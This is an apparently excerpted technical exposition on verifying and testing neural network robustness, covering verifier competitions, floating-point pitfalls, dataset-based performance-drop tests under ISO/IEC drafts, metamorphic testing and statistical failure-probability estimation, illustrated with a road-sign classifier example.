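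Some formal calculations, however, need only P, such as finding the range of possible outputs. At ε = 0.15, an exact method can prove that y always lies between 0.1 and 1.1 without anyone specifying the expected response. An engineer can even calculate the range first and apply several requirements to it later. But the range alone does not determine whether the network is acceptable. It satisfies "y is positive" but violates "y moves by at most 0.5", so the verdict depends on which requirement is chosen.

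The range the tool supplied, "y lies between 0.1 and 1.1", is formally a Q, but the network meets it by construction. It therefore describes how the network responds rather than how anyone expects it to respond. A badly trained network would also get a range and meet it just as well.

Ranges can also lose information needed to check a Q that is specified later. Suppose the score for class B is s, the score for class A is s + 0.1, and s can be anything from 0 to 0.8. The range for A is 0.1 to 0.9 and the range for B is 0 to 0.8. These overlap, so the ranges alone cannot show that A always scores higher, although it does. A verifier given Q can bound the difference between the scores directly and find that it is always 0.1.

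A search for the largest stable region leaves only one number in P open, ε. The engineer still has to specify the rest of P, including the shape of the region (here a square), and Q, which defines "stable". The worked network is stable for every ε below 0.175 if the class has to stay A, but the limit drops to 0.125 if y may move by at most 0.5.

A formal method needs a precise specification, but the person running it does not always have to write one. Urban and Miné describe Astrée, a program that analyses aircraft code of up to a few million lines for run-time errors, such as invalid array accesses and arithmetic errors. Its users do not have to specify these errors, because the C language standard already defines them. A similar tool could check a neural network's code for overflow without anyone describing the network's task. But no language standard defines how a road-sign classifier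 should respond to fog, so someone has to write that specification.

The need for a precise Q also limits what engineers can verify. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network. A proof of robustness only compares the network's answers with one another or with a known label.

### What verifiers can handle

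Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition tested thirteen tools, and its main track had 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, solved 3,164 of them, or about 94%. It reported 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

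That share does not carry over to neural networks in general. The people who propose a benchmark choose its networks, perturbations and time limits, and under the rules the time limits in one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, chiefly weights) and 30 inputs each. On the other hand, some proposers had removed the instances that simple methods could solve, which makes their benchmarks harder than a random selection. Results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

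| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Average time limit | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| cGAN (generated road images) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes | 95% |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |

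Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. When researchers first worked on these problems, verification took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Parameter count alone seems to be a poor guide to difficulty. Some networks in the cGAN row are far larger than those for CIFAR-100, but only five inputs vary, so a verifier has much less to search.

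The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs, each represented by 150,528 input values. Its 18 instances range from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel. The vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, have fewer than 80,000 parameters because their proposers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible.

Another benchmark uses networks that researchers trained to be easy to prove robust. Before selecting the instances, they ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer, and the share was 14% for one network. The competition used 60 of these instances, chosen to include many slow ones, and the best tool solved 63% of them.

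The results also indicate how much such training can reduce accuracy. One of the networks classified 84% of small photographs correctly and was provably robust on 66% when each brightness value could change by 2 levels out of 255. Another network, trained for changes of 8 levels, classified only 57% correctly and was provably robust on 35%. Fog would change many pixels in a camera image by far more than 8 levels.

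The benchmark closest to the carmaker's task uses German road signs. It has three photographs for each of three networks and sets ε to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 brightness levels, giving 45 instances with a limit of 480 seconds each. Solving them all would establish how the networks behave only around those nine photographs.

Fairly simple methods can solve many instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, first searches for a counterexample by repeatedly changing the input in the direction that most reduces the margin. If that fails, it tries a proof with straight-line bounds, without splitting the problem into parts as branch and bound does. It solved 1,551 instances, about 46% of the track. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so branch and bound is most useful for proofs.

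### Proofs about exact numbers and networks that round

The worked proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers usually round after each operation, a system called floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give a simple example of the consequences. SoftSign, like ReLU, is a function that a unit applies to its input. It is a common replacement for sigmoid functions, which take more computation:

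SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

A proof that the result never falls when x rises is correct in exact arithmetic but false for the program, which uses 32-bit arithmetic. In the program, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while a slightly larger input, about 15.000003, gives a smaller result, about 0.93749994.

With rounding, (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c), so two chips that add the same numbers in different orders may produce different outputs. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 told participants that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one type of hardware but not on another. They published two sets of results, one with a small tolerance and one without.

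A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold on a chip that rounds. In the worked network at ε = 0.17, the exact minimum of y is 0.02, so the class provably stays A. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the car's chip rounds h₁ and h₂ to the nearest eighth. At the corner (0.67, 0.23), it rounds h₁ from 0.9 to 0.875 and h₂ from 0.44 to 0.5, so it calculates y = −0.125 and reports class B. Real chips are much more precise, but real networks perform millions of operations, and rounding errors can accumulate.

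If the engineer can bound the rounding error, a stricter Q solves the problem. In this example, rounding changes h₁ and h₂ by at most 0.0625 each, so y changes by at most 0.1875. A proof that y > 0.1875 in exact arithmetic therefore guarantees class A on the chip. The proof covers a smaller region, however, because the network meets this stricter requirement only for ε below about 0.128.

The verifier also rounds, which is a separate source of error. α,β-CROWN, for example, calculates with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers. A tool can guard against this error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. According to its developers, PyRAT accounts for floating-point errors when it runs on a CPU.

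The most direct solution would be to verify the code that runs in the car. Manino and colleagues tested whether existing software verifiers can do this. They wrote 912 verification problems with known correct answers as C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, eight leading tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the problems, wrong verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. At present, therefore, engineers can choose between proofs that scale to useful networks but assume idealised arithmetic and tools that model the real arithmetic but rarely finish.

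Urban and Miné argue that a tool whose soundness depends on exact arithmetic must disclose this. Aviation's certification standard has a comparable rule for conventional software. Verification of the source code counts for the compiled program only if the compilation is also certified.

### How reliable the verifiers are

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain mistakes, which are hard to detect because the right answer to most verification problems is unknown. When tools disagree, VNN-COMP checks the counterexample from the tool that reported a violation. If the counterexample is valid, the tool that reported a proof loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer would have earned it 10. But if two tools "prove" a false property and nobody finds a counterexample, both receive full marks.

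Since 2026, the organisers have required a counterexample's input to satisfy P exactly. In earlier years, it could lie slightly outside P and still count, so two contradictory answers could both be correct. If the output violates Q only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, a framework that builds networks whose robustness is mathematically proved in advance, so the right answer is known without running a verifier. One method calculates the exact size of the stable region and then sets ε just below it. For the worked network, whose limit is 0.175, one could choose ε = 0.1749. The smallest y is then 0.0004, and a verifier that misapplies a tolerance of 0.001 could report a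 violation that does not exist.

Another method uses pairs of ReLUs with the same input s but different constants, for example ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s + 0.2), which is never negative. If s lies between −1 and 1, a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs independently with intervals computes a lower bound of −1.2 for the difference. Thousands of such pairs make the bounds very loose without changing the right answer.

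Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers and report several previously unreported problems with numerical tolerances, along with a previously unreported programming error, in popular tools. Different constructions also exposed different weaknesses, such as loose bounds or inefficient searching. The results show that a tool can do well in competitions and still contain undetected errors. Because the networks are artificial, the results do not measure how often verifiers fail on networks in use.

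Instances that are robust by construction reveal a verifier's false alarms and its failures to find a proof. Because "robust" is always the right answer for these instances, they cannot reveal a false proof, which is the more dangerous mistake. To detect false proofs, testers need networks with counterexamples that are known but hard to find. VNN-COMP includes one such benchmark, SoundnessBench, and half of the logic puzzles in SAT ReLU also have known solutions.

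In the 2026 main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such answers, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved instances and had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months.

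Some "unsat" answers in the competition are not proofs. SobolBox samples the inputs and optimises from the most promising points, and its developer describes its "unsat" answers as high-confidence but unsound. NNV and n2v include a method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. A user who needs a proof therefore has to know which method produced the answer.

Ladner and colleagues set a longer-term goal of requiring tools to produce a checkable proof with every "unsat" result. A second, simpler program could then confirm the reasoning without relying on the first, though it would still check against the same P and Q.

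## How test data can carry the expected response unstated

An engineer who has labelled photographs of signs in fog can test the road-sign network without writing a condition Q for fog, simply by counting how often the network is right:

accuracy = (number of photographs xᵢ with label(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / (number of photographs)

Here yᵢ is the label that a person gave to photograph i, and it supplies the right answer for that photograph. The selection of photographs determines which conditions matter and in what proportions. The metric, in this case accuracy, determines which errors count.

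This test has a condition on the output, label(xᵢ) = yᵢ, but it is general enough to use unchanged for perturbations as different as fog, rain and a scratched lens. If a perturbation changes the right answer, as a quarter turn does for a keep-right sign, the person labelling the photographs writes down the new answer. The test also works with photographs of real fog, whereas a verifier would need a formula for the fog, and nobody has one.

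The metric can miss things the team cares about. Accuracy counts the scores of 0.98 and 0.70 in the earlier fog example as equally right, so it cannot capture a limit on how far the score may move or a preference that it fall with visibility. It also counts reading 50 as 60 and reading 50 as 120 as equally wrong. An engineer who cares about such differences has to choose a metric that uses the scores or weights the errors, and this choice states part of the expected response explicitly.

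### Measuring a drop in performance

The simplest way to use such data is to compare two test results. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describes the procedure as follows:

1. Choose a metric M that suits the task.
2. Set a threshold, the largest acceptable drop.
3. Measure M on data from normal conditions.
4. Measure M in the same way on data from abnormal conditions.
5. Subtract, and compare the result with the threshold.

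drop = M(normal) − M(abnormal)

The abnormal data may be photographs from a foggy week, clear photographs with noise added by a program, or adversarial examples. The network passes if the measured drop is below the threshold. ISO/IEC considers the method especially useful for conditions outside the domain.

The drop in performance doesn't measure how well a network performed to begin with. With a threshold of 5 points, a network that goes from 95% to 88% in fog fails, while one that goes from 50% to 48% passes, although the first is far better in fog. A network that labels every photograph "50 km/h" has no drop if both sets contain the same share of 50 km/h signs. The rule in the draft covers only the drop, so an assessor should also set a minimum for performance in fog.

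### Three types of dataset

ISO/IEC distinguishes three types of data for statistical assessment. Two are contrastive, meaning they contain normal and abnormal data that differ mainly in the condition under test.

| Type | Contents | Example for fog | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common dataset | one collection, representative of a domain | ordinary road photographs, to which a program adds fog during the test | methods that transform the inputs automatically |
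| Contrastive data, paired item by item | pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition | each sign photographed from the same spot in clear air and in fog | direct tests of the response to a perturbation |
| Contrastive data, paired set by set | two collections that differ mainly in the condition | 1,000 clear photographs and 1,000 foggy ones of other signs | measuring performance drops |

Common datasets take the least work, because the engineer can reuse an existing test set. Some methods that use them, such as metamorphic tests, do not need labels. But the fog is artificial, so the result depends on the program that draws the fog.

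Pairs of real photographs avoid that problem but are hard to get. The photographer has to return to the same spot in different weather, when the light has changed and a parked van may block the sign. ISO/IEC also suggests searching existing collections for suitable pairs, or transforming each normal item to make its abnormal counterpart.

Two separate sets are easier to collect, and the draft allows them to differ in size and source. But then every difference between the sets besides fog also contributes to the drop in accuracy. Suppose the network reads 95% of large motorway signs correctly and 80% of small signs on country roads, whatever the weather. If 80% of the clear photographs and 53% of the foggy ones show motorways, accuracy is 92% on the clear set and 88% on the foggy set. The 4-point drop looks like an effect of fog, but it comes from the smaller share of motorway signs in the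 foggy set.

### What still has to be explicit

Data cannot replace every written statement. In Part 1, ISO (2021) gives an example of a goal that is too vague even for a statistical test, namely that a network must be robust to inputs unlike those in its training data. The same network could meet this goal fully or not at all, depending on which inputs the tester picks. For a test of the performance drop in fog, the carmaker has to write down at least:

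- the domain, such as road signs in Germany by daylight, at least 20 pixels wide in the picture
- the kind of perturbation, such as natural fog with visibility between 50 and 200 metres
- the metric, such as the share of correct labels
- the threshold, such as a drop of less than 5 points

The draft also requires the organisation to document and justify how it selected, generated or transformed the data. This matters more in testing than in formal verification, because the test data contain part of the requirement. In Part 1, ISO notes that there is no general method for deciding whether a dataset is relevant, and that this often depends on human judgement.

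The draft is not entirely consistent about the perturbation. In the clause on the life cycle, ISO/IEC recommends that the organisation begin with "a formal description of the type of challenges, their variability, their intensity". In the clause on datasets, it says that statistical assessment uses data in which the robustness dimension, meaning the condition under test, is "not formally defined, but captured implicitly". The two passages are compatible if "formal" in the first means only "orderly and in writing". The line about visibility in the list above is formal in that sense, but only photographs can show how fog of that density looks to the camera.

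The second passage is still too broad, because if a program produces the abnormal data by blurring each image by a stated amount, the program defines the perturbation exactly. The passage's clause on datasets is about omitting the perturbation, which belongs to P, while the draft's note on formal methods is about omitting the expected response, Q. When a program adds the blur and people supply the labels, P is explicit and Q is in the data, but with labelled photographs of real fog, much of both is in the data.

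### A worked example: from 92% to 88%

Suppose the carmaker sets a threshold of 5 points and tests the network on 1,000 clear photographs and 1,000 foggy photographs of different signs, this time with the same mix of roads in both sets. Accuracy is 92% on the clear set and 88% on the foggy set. The measured drop of 4 points is below the threshold, so the network passes under the draft's rule.

Another 2,000 photographs would give a slightly different result. The standard error, which measures this random variation, is

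√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0134

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.6 points, to either side of the measured value, so it runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 points. The true drop could well be 6 points, which is over the threshold.

ISO's Part 1 lists an appropriate statistical test among the main criteria for deciding whether a network is robust. The carmaker's network would not pass a test that required confidence that the drop is below 5 points. With the same accuracies, the carmaker would need about 6,900 photographs in each set to bring the upper end of the interval down to 5. The rule in the Part 3 draft compares only the measured drop with the threshold, so whoever sets the threshold should also specify whether it applies to the measured drop or to the upper end of the interval.

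Now suppose instead that the photographs are pairs, each showing the same sign in clear air and in fog, with these results:

| | Right in fog | Wrong in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in clear air | 830 | 90 | 920 |
| Wrong in clear air | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is again 92% and 88%. For pairs, the standard error of the drop depends on the answers that changed from right to wrong or back:

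√(90 + 50 − (90 − 50)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0118

The interval is 1.7 to 6.3 points, only slightly narrower than before. Pairing reduces the uncertainty much more when few answers change. If 40 answers became wrong and none became right, the interval would be 2.8 to 5.2 points.

The pairs also give a better estimate of how many outputs changed than two separate sets could. Fog turned 90 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, so at least 140 outputs changed, or 14%. The outputs for the 30 signs that the network misread both times may also have changed, from one wrong label to another, which would bring the total to as much as 17%. With only the accuracies of 92% and 88%, the share of changed outputs could be anything from 4% to 20%, so the drop of 4 points does not mean that 96% of outputs stayed the same.

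A performance drop therefore does not measure stability, and the difference can matter in use. If the label keeps changing while the car follows one sign through drifting fog, the downstream software has to handle those changes, even if some are corrections.

Real tests show the same effect. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture, on a set of exam questions with the pictures flipped from top to bottom. On average across nine models, the flip changed 8.3% of answers from right to wrong and 4.1% from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, although at least 12.4% of the answers had changed.

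### ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2

Researchers have used labelled data in this way for years, mostly with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C to standardise tests of robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), describes 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each. Every corrupted image keeps the label of the original, which implies that a network should recognise the object in all 75 versions.

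The 2018 version scores a network in two ways, both relative to AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. In the formulas, Eₛ is the error rate at severity s of one corruption, and E₀ is the error rate on clean images:

corruption error = Σ Eₛ / Σ Eₛ(AlexNet)

relative corruption error = Σ (Eₛ − E₀) / Σ (Eₛ(AlexNet) − E₀(AlexNet))

Relative corruption error compares how much each network's error rate rises from clean to corrupted images, so it can disagree with corruption error. Suppose AlexNet has an error rate of 44% on clean images and 74% on corrupted ones, while a newer network has 24% and 54%. The newer network's corruption error is 73%, a clear improvement, but its relative corruption error is 100%, because both networks' error rates rise by 30 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich similarly found that relative robustness hardly changed from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNet networks.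 Most of the apparent progress on corrupted images came from better performance on all images.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a new test set with no named perturbation, built by following the original collection process as closely as possible. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, and 3 to 15 points lower on a new version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The networks ranked in nearly the same order by accuracy on the old and new sets. The paper attributes the drops to slightly harder images rather than to years of tuning networks to the old test sets.

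Both ImageNet sets fit the same written description and count as normal data, yet accuracy on them differs by more than twice the carmaker's threshold. If one supplier provided the clear photographs and another the foggy ones, a difference that large could appear even without fog. One precaution is to compare two clear sets, one from each supplier, before attributing a drop in accuracy to the weather.

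### Current models

ImageNet-C was meant to test networks on corruptions they had not seen in training, so the 2018 paper rules out training on any of the benchmark's 75. Many vision models now train on images scraped from the web, where blur, noise and compression are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests such models on anything unfamiliar. They searched LAION, a large collection of web images, for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar pictures.

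As a replacement, they designed six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. One replaces the tiles of an image with small pictures of similar colour, like a mosaic. Another covers parts of the object with stickers. The benchmark applies each distortion at five intensities to 273 images in each of 16 classes, which makes about 131,000 images. The 58 models in the study levelled off at similar scores on ImageNet-C, but their scores on the new set varied widely, which showed large differences in how they cope with new distortions.

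Li and colleagues checked in two ways whether the original label is still a reasonable expectation under distortions this strong. They showed distorted images to 19 people in 11,400 laboratory trials, and the best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions. They also trained one model on other images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy on the benchmark rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the images still contained enough information to identify the object. Accuracy on undistorted images stayed above 99%. The large gain also shows that a benchmark is a poor measure of performance under unfamiliar conditions once a model has trained on the same distortions.

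Saxena and colleagues tested vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, all with publicly available weights. The study did not include the large commercial models. It applied 49 kinds of change to the pictures, 42 of them at three severities, which gives 133 settings. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests. MMBench mostly requires looking at the picture, while MMMU-Pro consists of harder, exam-style questions. The table shows average drops, in points, for the nine models in the main comparison:

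| Change to the picture | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold enlargement by interpolation | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Top-to-bottom flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| "Glass" blur, lowest severity | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Left-to-right flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Conversion to grey | 3.2 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 5 points, these models would on average fail the inverted-colours test on MMBench but pass it on MMMU-Pro. The models, the change and the metric are the same, so the result depends on the questions. When the researchers removed the pictures entirely, accuracy fell by 47 points on MMBench but by only 12 on MMMU-Pro. The models could answer many MMMU-Pro questions almost as well from the text alone, and accuracy on such questions cannot fall much when the picture gets worse.

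The number of failures also depends on whether the threshold is absolute or relative. Saxena and colleagues call a drop in accuracy catastrophic if it exceeds 10 percentage points, and severe if it exceeds a tenth of the model's original accuracy. Google's Gemma 3 model answered 33% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly with clean pictures, so a loss of more than 3.3 points counts as severe. Its loss was severe in 27% of the 133 settings and catastrophic in none.

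The study's finest distinctions are less reliable. The study classes a drop of up to 1 point as benign and a drop of 1 to 3 points as mild. MMBench contributed 869 questions, and at the lowest severity about 2.8% of answers typically changed between right and wrong. By the formula for pairs, a single model's drop is uncertain by about 1.1 points either way, which is more than the 1-point benign range.

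The left-to-right flip also shows a risk of reusing labels. The study keeps the original answer after each change. If a question asks what is to the left of the dog, flipping the picture changes the correct answer, and a model that gives the new answer is marked wrong. Part of the 6.9-point drop might therefore come from such questions rather than from a weakness in the models. Wrong labels in the original data cause a similar problem, which a later section covers.

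### Conditions that nobody collected

A test set can reveal problems that nobody would have thought to specify. Saxena and colleagues found that darkening pictures to a tenth of their brightness lowered the MMBench score by only 1.6 points, while a glass blur that is barely noticeable by comparison lowered it by 8.1. An engineer who wrote specifications only for changes that look serious to people might well have left out the blur.

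Results under one condition do not reliably predict results under another, even for the same kind of perturbation. For the Qwen models in the study, glass blur lowered scores by 7.0 points at the lowest severity, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the highest. A tester who used only the strongest blur, assuming weaker blur would be easier, would have underestimated the effect of blur. In 30% of cases across all models and corruptions on MMBench, the drop shrank at some point as severity increased. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since many drops were small, but the glass blur pattern recurred in several model families.

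For a condition that is missing from the data, the test provides no direct evidence at all. Rare conditions are easily missed. If one road photograph in 2,000 shows sleet, a random sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of containing none:

(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

About 6,000 photographs would be needed for a 95% chance of including at least one taken in sleet, and one is far too few to measure accuracy in those conditions. Overall accuracy would barely show the problem, because a network that misread every sign in sleet would lose at most 0.05 percentage points on a representative sample. Engineers therefore have to think of rare conditions and deliberately collect photographs of them. ISO/IEC requires organisations to test perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, since fog at night may be worse than either fog or darkness alone. Even at a single severity,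 the 49 changes in the vision-language study would form 1,176 pairs.

A proof has a similar limit, but P is written down, so a reviewer can see that it leaves out sleet. To find the same gap in a test set, the reviewer has to look through the photographs or trust a description that may mention only "bad weather".

One remedy is to keep collecting test data after the system is in use. ISO/IEC requires regular tests of operating networks on fresh, representative data, using the thresholds from the original validation. It also describes a "bottom-up" process, in which engineers study failures in the field to find previously unknown kinds of perturbation. The carmaker could add sleet to the test set this way, but only after its cars had driven through it and someone had noticed and labelled the photographs.

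## Statistical methods that need a written specification

A carmaker with labelled photographs can test a network without writing a condition Q, but only in situations that someone has photographed and labelled. Other statistical methods need no labels but, like a verifier, start from a written P and Q. They measure the share of inputs meeting P that violate Q. Formal methods are therefore not the only ones that need a specification. In the 2026 verifier competition, for example, the sampling tool SobolBox used the same VNN-LIB files as the tools that produce proofs.

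### Metamorphic tests

A *metamorphic test* changes an input in a known way and compares the outputs before and after. The tester needs to know how the two outputs should be related, but not the right output for either input. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that includes two kinds of metamorphic test. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as swapping two neighbouring letters to imitate a typing error. A directional test makes a change that should shift the output in a certain direction, such as adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline.

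If s(x) is the score for positive sentiment, the two expected responses are roughly:

invariance: label(x′) = label(x), or |s(x′) − s(x)| ≤ 0.1

directional, after a negative phrase: s(x′) ≤ s(x) + 0.1

The tolerance of 0.1 is part of the specification and affects the result. A tweet on the border between neutral and negative passes the invariance test if a typing error changes its label but moves its score by only 0.02. A tweet whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.70 also passes if its label stays the same.

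In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues applied these tests to three commercial services, using airline tweets that nobody had labelled. The table shows how often each service failed:

| Change to the tweet | Expected response | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | no change | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Random web address or user name added | no change | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
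| Place name replaced | no change | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Negative phrase added | not more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Positive phrase added | not more negative | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |

The paper presents tests with high failure rates, so these figures overstate how often the services failed in general, and the services may have changed in the years since. The results still show that unlabelled text can expose faults if someone has written down what should happen to the output.

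A system that calls every tweet "negative" passes all five tests. CheckList therefore also includes short sentences with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which should be classified as positive or neutral. Google's service failed 54.2% of these simple negations. The tester has to supply labels again for this part of CheckList.

Thinking about expected responses in advance also seems to help testers. Microsoft's team spent about five hours with CheckList and found many unknown bugs in a service that it had already tested extensively. In a separate experiment, 18 people had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked without guidance found 2.2 significant bugs on average, while those with a list of language skills to consider found 5.5. Each group had only six people. They wrote only tests with known answers, so the experiment does not show how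 much the metamorphic tests contribute.

ISO/IEC classifies CheckList as a targeted assessment, suitable when engineers understand a perturbation well enough to model it. The assessor compares the percentage of failed tests with a threshold set beforehand. That percentage estimates the probability that a randomly chosen tweet with a randomly chosen typing error breaks Q.

### Failure probability

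Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define such a probability for any network and any property that a computer can check. Their method needs a distribution D over the inputs that meet P, and a function v(x) that is zero or more when x breaks Q. For a road sign, v(x) can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. This is the verifier's margin with its sign reversed. The *failure probability* is then

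p = probability that v(x) ≥ 0 when x is drawn from D

Webb and colleagues argue that a large network for a self-driving car will almost certainly have some counterexamples. A verifier returns the same answer, "sat", for a network that fails on one input in a billion and for one that fails on half of them. The failure probability distinguishes the two networks, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes it as a generalisation of verification around a single input.

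The generalisation is not exact. If p is above zero, a counterexample exists, but p can also be zero when counterexamples exist. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the counterexamples may lie in a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting.

For the two-input network from the section on verifiers, the verifier returned only the counterexample (0.7, 0.2), whereas a statistical method estimates p, the probability that the class changes. With ε = 0.2, x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. Within this square, the class changes wherever 3x₂ ≤ x₁, which is a triangle with corners at (0.6, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.233). The triangle's area is about 0.00167 and the square's is 0.16, so if every point in the square is equally likely, p is 1/96, or about 1.04%.

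### How many samples it takes

The simplest way to estimate p is to draw n inputs from D, run the network on each and count the failures. The chance that all n draws miss the triangle is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1/96, 100 samples miss every failure about 35% of the time, and 300 samples about 4% of the time.

In practice the assessor does not know p and has to reason backwards from a run without failures. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have a 5% chance. For large n, it is about

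p ≤ 3/n

After 300 samples without a failure, this gives a bound of about 1% (0.99% more precisely). The true failure rate in the example is 1.04%, so the bound is wrong in the 4% of runs that miss the triangle. This is consistent with 95% confidence, which allows the bound to be wrong in up to 5% of runs.

To support a failure rate of one in a billion, the assessor needs about 3 billion samples without a single failure. At a thousandth of a second each, they would take 35 days. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) cites aviation guidance that the probability of certain very serious failures should not exceed 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. A network that reads ten photographs a second reads 36,000 in an hour. If every misreading counted as such a failure, the limit per photograph would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the test would take more than 3,000 years. Most misreadings do far less harm, so engineers can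 usually justify a looser limit, but they have to derive it from the rest of the system.

Estimating p takes even more samples than bounding it. When p is small, the assessor needs about 384/p samples to estimate it to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence. That is roughly 36,500 samples for the triangle and 384 billion for a rate of one in a billion.

### The distribution is part of the specification

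A verifier needs only the set of inputs that meet P. A sampler also needs to know how likely each input is, and this can change the answer completely. The table gives the exact failure probability of the two-input network for four distributions on the same square:

| How the two inputs vary | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| independently, all shifts up to 0.2 equally likely | 1/96, or 1.04% |
| independently, each shift the average of two such draws | 1/3,456, or 0.03% |
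| independently, each by exactly 0.2 up or down | 1/4, or 25% |
| both by the same amount, up to 0.2 | 0 |

The second row describes noise that is usually small. In the last row, the inputs rise and fall together, as two pixels might when the light changes, so the samples lie on a diagonal line that never touches the triangle. P, Q and the verifier's counterexample are the same in every row.

None of these rows is correct for every case. If the carmaker is worried about electrical noise in the camera, the engineer should measure that noise and sample from it. Uniform sampling is common because it is easy, but it is an assumption about what the car will encounter.

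As the number of inputs grows, a deliberate attack can have a much larger effect than random noise. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixels whose weights all have the same size. Each pixel can shift by up to ε, and a shift of ε in one pixel moves the score by one unit. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction moves the score by 3,072 units. Independent uniform noise typically moves it by only about 32, because most of the shifts cancel out. If the label changes at 1,536 units, the attacker needs half the permitted change, while random noise changes the label with a probability below 10⁻¹⁶⁶, too rarely for random sampling to find the failure. Webb and colleagues therefore warn that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

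### Multilevel splitting

For rare failures, Webb and colleagues adapt *multilevel splitting*, a technique from the 1950s that breaks one improbable event into a series of fairly probable ones. It works as follows:

1. Draw N inputs from D and calculate v for each.
2. Set a level that the worst tenth of the inputs reach, where "worst" means closest to breaking Q.
3. Discard the other inputs and copy the survivors until there are N again.
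4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls back below the level. The acceptance rule also keeps the copies distributed according to D within the remaining region.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a stricter level, until the level reaches v = 0.
6. Multiply the fractions that survived at each level.

In the two-input network, an input violates Q when y ≤ 0. A tenth of the square has y ≤ 0.21, and 10.4% of that part has y ≤ 0. The product is 0.0104, the same 1/96 as before, but neither stage required estimating a probability below one in ten.

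The number of network runs grows with the number of levels. Each tenfold drop in the probability adds one level, whereas in plain sampling it multiplies the number of runs by ten. With the settings from Webb and colleagues' first experiment, a level takes about 10 million runs. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes nine levels and under 100 million runs, compared with 384 billion for plain sampling.

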